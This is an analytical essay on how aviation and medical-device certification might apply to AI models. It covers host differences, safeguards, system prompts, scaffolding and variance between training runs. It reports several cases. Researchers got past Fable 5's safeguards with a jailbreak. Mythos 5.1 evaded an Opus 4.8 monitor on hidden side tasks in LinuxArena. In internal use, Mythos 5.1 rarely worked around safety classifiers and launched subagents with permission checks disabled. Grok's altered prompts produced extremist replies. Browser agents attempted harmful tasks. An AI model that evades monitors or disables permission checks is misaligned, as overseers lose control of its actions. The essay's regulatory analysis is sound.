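Moonshot AI measured the differences for its Kimi K2 models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search engine, by writing a command in a fixed format. It checks how closely the host's decisions to call a tool agree with those from Moonshot's own service, and how many of the commands have a valid format. These are some of the results for the K2 Thinking model on November 15, 2025:

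| Host | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | at least 73% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 99.0% | at least 73% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% | at least 73% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6% | at least 73% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.1% | 68.1% |

The agreement score combines two proportions: how many of the host's tool calls Moonshot's service also made, and how many of Moonshot's calls the host made. Because of random sampling, Moonshot's service agreed with itself only 76% of the time on average, so a threshold of 73% is less lenient than it looks. Moonshot measured this ordinary variation first and judged the hosts against it, and a regulator would have to do the same.

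The results for another version, K2 0905, suggest a cause. On four hosts, between 72% and 73% of the model's commands were in a valid format. When Moonshot tested two popular open-source inference programs, SGLang scored 73% and vLLM scored 76%. Four companies are unlikely to have made separate mistakes of the same size, so I suspect they were mostly running the standard software unmodified. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also describes tool calling with this model as broken under vLLM's default setup.

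Part of the gap came from steps Moonshot performed outside the weights. Its own service renamed the labels on earlier tool calls to match the model's expected input format. Moonshot advised hosts to do the same, and to add software that forces each command into the correct structure. A host that had downloaded perfect weights and confirmed their hash could still have lacked both the renaming step and the software.

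Moonshot has since replaced this test with a broader one that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. The new test includes long mathematics problems, which expose memory bugs and quantization damage that shorter tests miss. Moonshot also now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems before release. That timing makes sense because hosts differ most just after a model comes out, when inference programs still need changes to support it, according to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*.

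Independent measurements show that the problem persists. In August 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with its own reference deployment of each model's official weights. The comparison covers tool calls, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents, in equal parts. On the academic questions, some hosts of GLM-5.2 got at most half the reference score because they cut off the model's output before it had finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

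By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference score. Cerebras, Groq and Novita scored between 90% and 93%, Together scored 81%, and Google Vertex scored 78%. A result above 100% is probably luck, since both the host's score and the reference score have a margin of error.

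Whether these are design or production differences depends on what each host promised. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists one host, Supernova, that openly labels its 4-bit version. If all of Supernova's servers run that version, the version counts as a new design. A host that claims to run the approved configuration but truncates answers has a production fault. Most hosts currently haven't promised anything that specific, because developers usually publish weights and advice rather than a binding specification.

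Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* shows what part of such a specification might look like. It lists the type and number of chips, the inference program and usually its exact version, the precision and the important settings for each reference deployment, in less than a page per model.

### Do these differences affect safety?

Most of this variation is arguably irrelevant to a safety licence. Rounding changes which of two almost equally likely words ranks first, but random sampling already changes which word the model picks. If a regulator has measured how often a model gives dangerous answers over thousands of random draws, a little more randomness should barely change that rate. The experiments with 64 attempts per problem support this, at least for mathematics.

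I think the reply is right about rounding itself, except in small tests. If a regulator asked 30 questions once each at temperature 0, a model could pass or fail depending on how busy the server was. The regulator can fix this by asking more questions, more times each, without inspecting any servers.

This defence is much weaker for the other differences. A truncated answer, a dropped token or a misread tool call can consistently shift behaviour in one direction. A safety classifier that receives its instructions through the same faulty software may fail too. There is little evidence on safety itself. Nils Durner reported on a personal blog that security evaluations of OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two setups. The setups used different chips and different inference programs, so the comparison does not show which was responsible,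 and it is one person's result. Still, a 10-point difference would use up any reasonable safety margin.

An average across hosts is also the wrong measure of misuse risk. Suppose that 14 hosts of a model comply with 1% of dangerous requests and a fifteenth complies with 10%. The average is only 1.6%, but an attacker can try all 15 and keep using the one that complies most often. Neither Moonshot's verifier nor the Artificial Analysis comparison of hosts tests refusals. Artificial Analysis launched a separate safety index on December 1, 2026, which scores models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Running those tests against each host would show whether any host has made a model easier to misuse.

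## Do system prompts, safeguards and scaffolding belong to the certified design?

Deployments with the same weights can differ because of rounding or mistakes. Developers also change the system prompt, safeguards and scaffolding on purpose, and sometimes sell the results as separate products.

### One model, two products

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology so that the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

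Fable and Mythos perform about equally well on most technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a set of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

The products differ much more on cybersecurity, as Anthropic reported for the previous versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, calls them "two configurations" with identical weights. In one test, the model had to write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to take control, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers had consistently flagged the cybersecurity tests, and on most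 interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8.

Suppose a regulator had tested only Fable 5.1 and issued a certificate that identified it only by the hash of its weights. Mythos 5.1 has the same hash, so the certificate would have covered it too, even though the regulator had never seen it write an exploit. If the regulator had instead tested Mythos and refused a certificate, the refusal would also have kept Fable from the public.

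The hash also wouldn't fully describe Fable, because other models write some of its answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. A user of one of these applications could therefore get answers from three different sets of weights. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves.

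The safeguards also contain trained models. In Fable 5.1, a program called a probe screens every conversation by examining the main model's activations, or intermediate results. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Because the probe depends on the main model's activations, quantizing that model could affect the probe too, and the two would have to be tested together.

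The FAA certifies some aircraft in a restricted category, for special purposes such as crop-dusting. Under § 21.187 of Part 21, the same aircraft can also have a certificate in an ordinary category. The applicant has to show that the aircraft meets each category's requirements when configured for it, and that the aircraft can be converted by adding or removing equipment by simple mechanical means. By analogy, Fable and Mythos would each need an approval, though the regulator could use much of the same evidence for both.

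Each approval would have to specify exactly which safeguards it covers. In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. Through separate verification programmes, it relaxes the biology safeguards for life scientists and the cybersecurity safeguards for security teams. "Mythos" may therefore refer to several configurations, and the rules on who can use each one are part of the protection.

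### When the safeguards changed and the model did not

The US government has already had to decide about a model of this kind. Anthropic released the first version, Fable 5, on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough to release a model in this class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards made the release possible and that they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

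Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30, after 19 days. Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers had tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong".

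Anthropic met the objection by changing a safeguard. A certificate limited to the weights would not have recorded that change. The episode is only partial evidence that the government was judging configurations, because it imposed and later lifted the controls on both products even though the new classifier was for Fable. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so the protection for that model was restricted access.

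A 99% block rate also gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic said that whatever got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, a regulator would want to know how often a persistent attacker succeeds, as well as the success rate per request.

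The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep adjusting it. The company later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Even before the export controls, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had a correction, dated two days after release, that referred to the "initial version" of the model's safeguards on developing advanced language models.

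If the safeguards belong to the certified design, somebody has to classify each change to them as major or minor. Aviation's test of "appreciable effect" works reasonably well here. Loosening a biology filter could let dangerous requests through along with harmless ones, so it should count as major until tests show otherwise. Rewording the notice users see when a filter blocks a request would be minor.

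### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is even easier to change than a classifier, as xAI found twice in 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's pay.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

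In early July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line that day.

A few days later, the company gave a different cause, saying that an update to software upstream of the bot had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. xAI's engineers removed instructions, compared the results and traced the behaviour mainly to three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so when users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

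That is accurate if it means that nobody had altered the weights, and an inspector who checked their hash would have found nothing wrong on either occasion. But the weights contributed, because a model that reliably refused to praise Hitler would have refused regardless of its instructions about tone. The Lion Air crash similarly required both a bad sensor reading and software that relied on it.

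If the approved design included the system prompt, the two incidents would come under different certificates. The May change departed from xAI's own specification, so it was a production fault, and comparing the live prompt with the approved one would have caught it. The reactivated instructions in July were probably a production fault too, since xAI called the code deprecated. The line about politically incorrect claims was deliberate and went to the whole service, so it was a design change. If the certificate named only the weights, it would cover none of the three.

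### Software that airlines may change themselves

Requiring approval for every edit to every system prompt would be impractical. Thousands of businesses write their own prompts for the same model, and most edits concern things like opening hours. Aviation had a category for software that customers could alter, called user-modifiable software. It appeared in Chapter 7 of the FAA's 2003 order on software approval, which the agency removed in 2018.

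Once the FAA had certified a system containing such software, an airline could change the modifiable part without asking the agency again. The manufacturer had to set limits on changes in advance and supply the procedure for making them. If a change would affect safety margins, the aircraft's operational capabilities, the crew's workload or the rest of the software, the software no longer counted as user-modifiable and the change needed design approval.

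The FAA required a protection mechanism between the modifiable part and the rest of the system, rather than relying on airlines to respect the limits. If that mechanism was software, it had to meet the highest software level in the system. "Protection integrity cannot depend on any activities of the user," the order stated, and nobody should be able to breach the protection by accident or on purpose. If an airline altered the protected software, it would violate the type design, and the aircraft could lose its type certificate.

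The FAA's scheme for user-modifiable software depends on a barrier between the part that changes and the part that doesn't. A system prompt resembles such software, because the model's developer leaves a space for it and the customer fills it without asking anyone, but a language model has no barrier of that kind.

The inference software joins the system prompt, the user's message and the answer so far into one sequence of tokens and runs it through the same weights. At each layer, the calculation for a token can draw on all the tokens before it. Refusals come from these same weights, so the prompt can affect whether the model refuses. An instruction to be playful and an instruction to ignore safety rules enter the calculation in the same way. Developers train models to give some instructions priority over others, but this training produces a measurable tendency, whereas the FAA asked for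 protection that holds whatever the user does.

Anthropic's results show that system prompts can make a model's behavior better or worse. When the company tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The model was also more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to state things it knew were false, if it judged the harm to be low. A business that deleted the safety instructions or added an instruction to mislead customers would change how safely the model behaved, and an airline could not make an equivalent change through user-modifiable software.

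There are also far too many possible prompts to test. The FAA faced a small version of this problem with trim values, which are adjustable settings. If a system had several that might affect safety, testing each one through its range was generally not enough, because certain combinations might be dangerous. The agency usually accepted only specific sets of values that the manufacturer had verified. Ten settings with five values each have 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, combinations. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 tokens long, which is a 1 followed by 500 zeros.

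The same order defined another category, option-selectable software, that suits system prompts better. The manufacturer validates the components and their combinations in advance, and the user chooses among them. An AI developer could offer customers a menu of tested prompts for jobs such as booking flights or explaining tax forms. This would work for many ordinary businesses but frustrate those with unusual needs. The developer would also have to minimize free text, since a customer could type new instructions into a box meant for the company's name.

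A separate safety classifier comes closer to the FAA's protection mechanism. It runs its own calculation, so it keeps working if a customer deletes instructions from the system prompt, and the customer can't edit it. The separation is incomplete because the classifier has to read the conversation, and a clever prompt can make the conversation look harmless. Fable's probe is less separate, since the system prompt affects the activations it examines.

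### The same model in different scaffolds

Scaffolding can change what a model can do as well as what it will do. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, compares agents by model, scaffold and task. For its first paper in 2025, researchers ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, such as programming and customer service, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000.

One of the leaderboard's tests, CORE-Bench, asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the leaderboard's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. When the organisers reviewed the second result by hand and corrected grading errors, it rose to 95%. With only 45 tasks, chance could easily move either score by several points, but not by 36. A regulator who had tested the model with the leaderboard's scaffold would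 have badly underestimated its ability.

Even a simple addition to the scaffold can improve a model's performance. ExploitBench, a test that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards up to 16 points for progress toward a working exploit. The model averaged 11.80 points when it worked uninterrupted. In a second set of runs, the scaffold sent the model an instruction to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a full exploit, and the average rose by about 7%, to 12.61.

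Few comparisons of this kind measure safety, but Anthropic reported one that does. It compared results with and without written reasoning before the model acts, a setting that many scaffolds control. In LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 tried to carry out hidden side tasks while Opus 4.8 monitored it. With the same weights and the same monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of attempts with reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it turned on.

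Refusals can also weaken when a chat model gets tools. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI and several partner institutions gave models control of a web browser and asked them to do 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused such requests in chat often attempted them as browser agents. When people reworded the requests to get past the refusals, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one based on its o1-preview model attempted 63. Developers have since trained newer models to refuse harmful tasks as agents, but the result still shows that refusals in chat are poor evidence of how a model will behave as an agent.

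The scaffold can also limit a model's performance in the tests meant to reveal the most danger. Mowshowitz quotes the Fable and Mythos 5.2 system card on exercises in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. The teams ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. Teams with better tools might therefore have got further with the same weights.

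### Engines and the aircraft they power

If the scaffold matters this much, a regulator might approve the model and its scaffold separately, as aviation does with engines and airframes. An engine has its own type certificate, which records its ratings and operating limits. The maker tests the engine on the ground, for example by firing birds into it, and must supply installation instructions.

A certified engine still can't be installed on just any aircraft. The FAA's rules for large airplanes require each engine to have a type certificate (§ 25.903) and the installation to follow the engine maker's instructions (§ 25.901). The aircraft manufacturer must show that its fuel system, fire protection and controls work with that engine, but it doesn't have to repeat the bird tests.

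The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the second approval is necessary. Boeing gave it larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. The engines worked properly, but in this position they changed how the airplane handled near a stall, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Testing an engine on a stand could not have revealed the need for MCAS, because the problem came from the combination of engine and airframe.

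Under a similar arrangement for AI, the certificate for the weights would come with installation limits. These might cover which tools the model may use, how long it may run without a person checking its work, and which actions need permission. The agent's builder would show that the scaffold kept within those limits and could rely on the developer's evidence for everything else, which would avoid a lot of repeated testing.

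The comparison with aircraft engines is weaker partly because there are far more scaffolds than aircraft types. An engine goes on a handful of aircraft types, each of which takes years and a great deal of money to develop, so regulators can examine every pairing of engine and aircraft. Thousands of programmers write scaffolds for language models, and a new one can take only an afternoon.

An engine also has a narrow connection to the aircraft. It takes in air, fuel and control signals and delivers thrust, heat and vibration, all of which engineers can measure and limit. A model connects to its scaffold through text, which can be a request for a poem or a command that deletes a database. Even a clear limit such as "no access to payment systems" could fail, because a model with a web browser could reach a payment page.

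Lastly, a model can add to its own scaffold while it works, whereas an engine does not alter the aircraft in flight. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on parts of a task. The model starts these subagents and writes their instructions, so that part of the scaffold does not exist until the work has begun. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching subagents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, an agent's permission system should not depend on the agent, just as the FAA wanted protection that didn't depend on the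 user.

The engine comparison therefore works best for a few widely used scaffolds, such as a developer's own programming tool. A regulator could approve those individually, much as the FAA approves an installation, and would need another method for the rest.

### Approve every configuration, or test the weights at their worst?

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by certifying only complete configurations, so that its evidence covered exactly what people use. If anyone changed the prompt, a classifier or the scaffold enough to affect safety, the certificate would not apply to the new configuration until someone had assessed the change.

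The drawback of including system prompts, safeguards and scaffolding in the certified design is the number of approvals. Different chips, inference software and precisions can already give 30 combinations. With four sets of safeguards, ten scaffolds and 50 system prompts, there would be 30 × 4 × 10 × 50 = 60,000. Grouping similar configurations would remove most of these, but there could still be too many for the available testers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before release and described its work as preliminary. At that pace, one team could have looked at five configurations in the ten weeks before Anthropic replaced version 5.1.

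The alternative is to certify the weights against the worst prompts and scaffolds anyone can devise. A model that passed would need only one approval, which would stay valid however its system prompt, safeguards or scaffolding changed. For weights that anyone can download, this is the only sensible approach, because whoever downloads them can leave out the safeguards. It also matters for models that developers don't release, since someone might steal the weights.

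No test can establish the worst case, however. Random sampling works well for estimating an average but is nearly useless for finding a rare exception. If one scaffold in a million made a model dangerous, a regulator who tried 2,995 at random would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. An attacker, by contrast, can start with methods that have worked on other models and improve them. Scaffolds also improve after the test, as the CORE-Bench result shows, so a model that passed one year might fail the next even though its weights hadn't changed.

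Developers can narrow the search by giving evaluators a model that rarely or never refuses. Anthropic trains a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, and gives some evaluators access to versions that lack harmlessness training. An evaluator who uses one can skip the search for a prompt that defeats refusals and test only how capable the model is with the best tools. Because the helpful-only version was trained differently, the result is only an estimate for the released weights.

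The worst-case test could also exclude useful products. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of its attempts at the Firefox test, and a regulator who judged only the weights might reasonably keep them from the public. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, but if its safeguards hold, it gives attackers little that they couldn't get from an older model. Some people would still ban both because they expect safeguards to fail eventually. That position is coherent, but it requires confidence that Fable's benefits are small or its safeguards are weak.

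The FAA's rule that protection must not depend on the user suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The certified design should include every part that the licence holder controls and relies on for safety. The regulator should then test that design against the worst it can find in the parts that other people control. How much belongs to the design will depend on how the developer releases the model:

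| Part | Fable, used through a customer's software | Grok on X | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anthropic | xAI | anyone can alter their copy |
| Safeguards | mostly Anthropic | xAI | whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | customer | xAI | whoever runs the model |
| Scaffolding | customer | xAI | whoever runs the model |

For Fable, the certificate would name the weights, the classifiers, the access rules and any fallback models that Anthropic controls. Customers could write any system prompts they liked, because the regulator would have tested the safeguards against hostile prompts. For Grok on X, xAI also writes the system prompt, so the prompt would be part of the design, and xAI would need a reason to believe that any new wording was safe. For downloaded weights, safeguards that the person downloading them can delete would not count toward the developer's certification.

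This doesn't settle how capable a customer's scaffold may make the model. As in engine certification, the certificate could set limits, in this case on tools and permissions, which the developer would enforce on its own servers where possible. It should also record the scaffolds the evaluators used and the model's scores with them. If a scaffold published later scored much higher with the same weights, the regulator would know that the original tests had understated the model's capabilities and could require the developer to repeat them.

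## What would a production certificate still cover?

Once a regulator has decided which parts of an AI product belong to the approved design, someone still has to make sure that what the company runs matches that design. In aviation, this is the purpose of the production certificate. AI companies do two things that might count as production. They train a model, which creates the weights, and they serve it, which means copying the weights to servers and running them with the right settings.

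### Is training a kind of manufacture?

An aircraft's type design includes its manufacturing processes as well as its drawings. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training recipe, which consists of the code, data and settings. If the recipe were the approved design, each model trained from it would be a unit, and running the recipe twice would be like building two aircraft from the same design. Whether the two models match depends on how much chance affects training.

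Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so researchers can rerun a recipe with a different seed and see what changes.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on standard tests. Such models may behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only some random starting weights. The models' accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test.

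They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the share of workers in those jobs who are women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A regulator who tested only accuracy would have considered the models interchangeable.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally similar within each size, but agreement between runs on individual questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in their training error. An inspector monitoring training could have flagged both, but would have seen nothing unusual in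 the other runs, even though they also disagreed with one another on individual questions.

Safety varies too, at least in small models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on a Llama model with about a billion weights that was trained further on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although random sampling of the answers may account for some of the gap. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that a much smaller Turkish model, trained using one recipe with three seeds, had 46, 30 and 59 failures on a single behaviour test. It concludes that two seeds are too few to distinguish a recipe's effect from chance at this scale.

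Ordinary error bars don't capture the variation between training runs, because they show only how much a score might change with a different sample of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the variation from sampling.

### Do two runs share the same weaknesses?

The most detailed evidence on safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 sets of training data, each with three pretraining runs, and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice. This produced 150 models with a billion weights each. The researchers collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They then compared the models in pairs:

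| What differs between the two models | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt that nearly always beats one also nearly always beats the other | Second model's failure rate on the first's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

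"Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten. Most of the fall in each column comes from starting a new pretraining run, and also changing the data makes little difference. When two models came from different runs of the same recipe, the same attack template out of 91 was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs.

This is a serious problem for a certificate based on the recipe, but the last column of the table shows that it is limited. A second run was vulnerable to most of the first run's worst prompts, so tests of one model are useful evidence about the next. The data also mattered more for models' overall failure rate, accounting for about half of the variation, although with a wide margin of error.

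Recording the seed in the certificate would not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and bit-identical starting weights. Models from the repeats and the original had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models sharing one pretraining run. Tiny numerical differences, like those that make two servers give different answers, can apparently build up during training and produce a noticeably different model.

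All these models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent. Few people can afford to test this properly, because it requires training a large model several times.

### Why the certificate should attach to the finished weights

A regulator could approve a recipe despite this variation if the recipe's average failure rate were far enough below the licence's limit. In the jailbreak study, a single model's overall failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. If a recipe's average were 5 points below the limit and the variation followed a normal distribution, about 7% of new runs would still exceed the limit.

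To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs were unacceptable, the regulator would need 299 acceptable runs in a row, the same number as for aircraft with missing bolts. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each training run of a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 4.5 million chip-hours, and the models a licence would be meant for are far larger.

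A developer normally trains a large model once and copies the result many times. The regulator can therefore test the finished weights and check every copy with a hash, without predicting how another training run would turn out. Weights from a second run are a new design, even if the training recipe is unchanged.

The recipe still belongs in the file as evidence. Investigators may need it to find the cause of a fault, and a regulator may want to know whether someone tampered with the training data. Some test evidence may also carry over. If a developer repeats only the safety training, the 0.984 correlation suggests that attacks on the old version are a good place to start testing the new one. But that correlation comes from pairs of models trained on the same safety examples in a different order, whereas a real update usually changes the examples.

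### Approving future changes in advance

Certifying each set of weights separately becomes impractical when a company retrains often. A safety classifier may need retraining whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, and a full approval could take longer than the attack stays useful.

The FDA has a solution to a similar problem in medicine. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but developers of AI devices want to keep improving them. So the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

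The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A plan should describe the specific changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA's 2025 edition has the same three parts. The method covers four stages:

1. The manufacturer collects new data and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
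2. It retrains the model by the procedure in the plan.
3. It tests the result against acceptance criteria that it set in advance.
4. It installs the update, tells users what has changed and monitors how the device performs.

At the third stage, the manufacturer should compare the new version with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version could allow a slow decline. If each update is allowed to be one point worse than the last, the tenth could be ten points worse than the device the FDA examined.

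If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the change. The record is important because a developer can easily try again with a new seed. Suppose a bad recipe produces a model that passes by luck 5% of the time. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about even (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). An inspector who saw only the successful model would not know about the other attempts.

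The FDA also requires the manufacturer to make the planned changes under its quality system, which is the medical counterpart of what a production certificate approves. In the approval process for the highest-risk devices, the agency must reject a plan if the company's manufacturing methods, facilities or controls break the quality system rules. A significant change that falls outside the plan or doesn't follow it probably needs a new application.

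A recent example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe how its maker, IMVARIA, used a plan to release a second version. The company added a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old model for patients without a lung capacity measurement. The researchers, who included IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease and 191 of the 217 who did not. The old version correctly identified 34 and 188.

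The FDA had approved the method of change, but the finished model still had to pass a fairly lenient test before release. Like the original, the new version had to correctly identify more than 30% of the people with the disease and more than 80% of those without it. It could also be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. The test used the same 300 patients as the first version's validation. If a company keeps judging updates on the same patients, it may gradually select versions that suit those patients.

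An AI regulator could use such a plan for a safety classifier, which has a narrow task and measurable errors. The plan might let the developer retrain the classifier on new attacks if it still blocked a fixed share of a secret test set and performed no worse than the approved version. The approach suits a general-purpose model less well because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that stay within the device's intended use, but a new chat model may change in thousands of ways and have no single intended use.

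Even in medicine, most makers of AI devices do not use these plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The *2025 Year in Review* by the consultancy Innolitics found that only 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared that year had one.

The FDA's guidance also allows plans in which devices change in different ways at different hospitals, or even for different patients. Copies that began bit-identical would then become different models, and a hash of the original would no longer show whether each one was acceptable.

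### Running a model under factory rules

For a typical large model, which a developer trains once, most of what a production certificate would cover happens on the servers that run it. The eCFR lists fifteen elements in the quality system rule, § 21.137. The table shows how each might apply to a company running a model, and whether it would survive, shrink or lapse.

| Element | In an aircraft factory | In a company running a model | Result |
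|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Design data control | Staff use only current, correct and approved design data | Servers receive only the approved weights, settings, prompts and safeguards | Survives |
| (b) Document control | Staff use only current quality procedures | Engineers follow current instructions for releasing and withdrawing versions | Survives |
| (c) Supplier control | Parts and services meet requirements, and suppliers' later faults get reported | The same applies to chips, cloud services and inference software | Survives |
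| (d) Manufacturing process control | Every process produces conforming parts | Copying needs a hash check; server setup still needs control | Shrinks |
| (e) Inspecting and testing | Staff inspect products and normally fly each aircraft | Software runs short checks on each server | Shrinks |
| (f) Test equipment control | Staff calibrate measuring tools | Staff check automatic graders against human judgement | Survives |
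| (g) Inspection and test status | Records show what has passed | Software labels each server as passed, failed or unchecked | Shrinks |
| (h) Nonconforming items | Staff set bad parts aside until an authorised person decides what to do | Bad servers receive no requests until an authorised person clears them | Survives |
| (i) Corrective and preventive action | The company removes the causes of faults | The same | Survives |
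| (j) Handling and storage | Staff protect parts from damage | Software computes a fresh hash after storage or transfer | Shrinks |
| (k) Quality records | The company keeps records for 5 years, or 10 for critical components | Logs show which configuration produced each answer | Survives |
| (l) Internal audits | The company checks that it follows its own system | The same | Survives |
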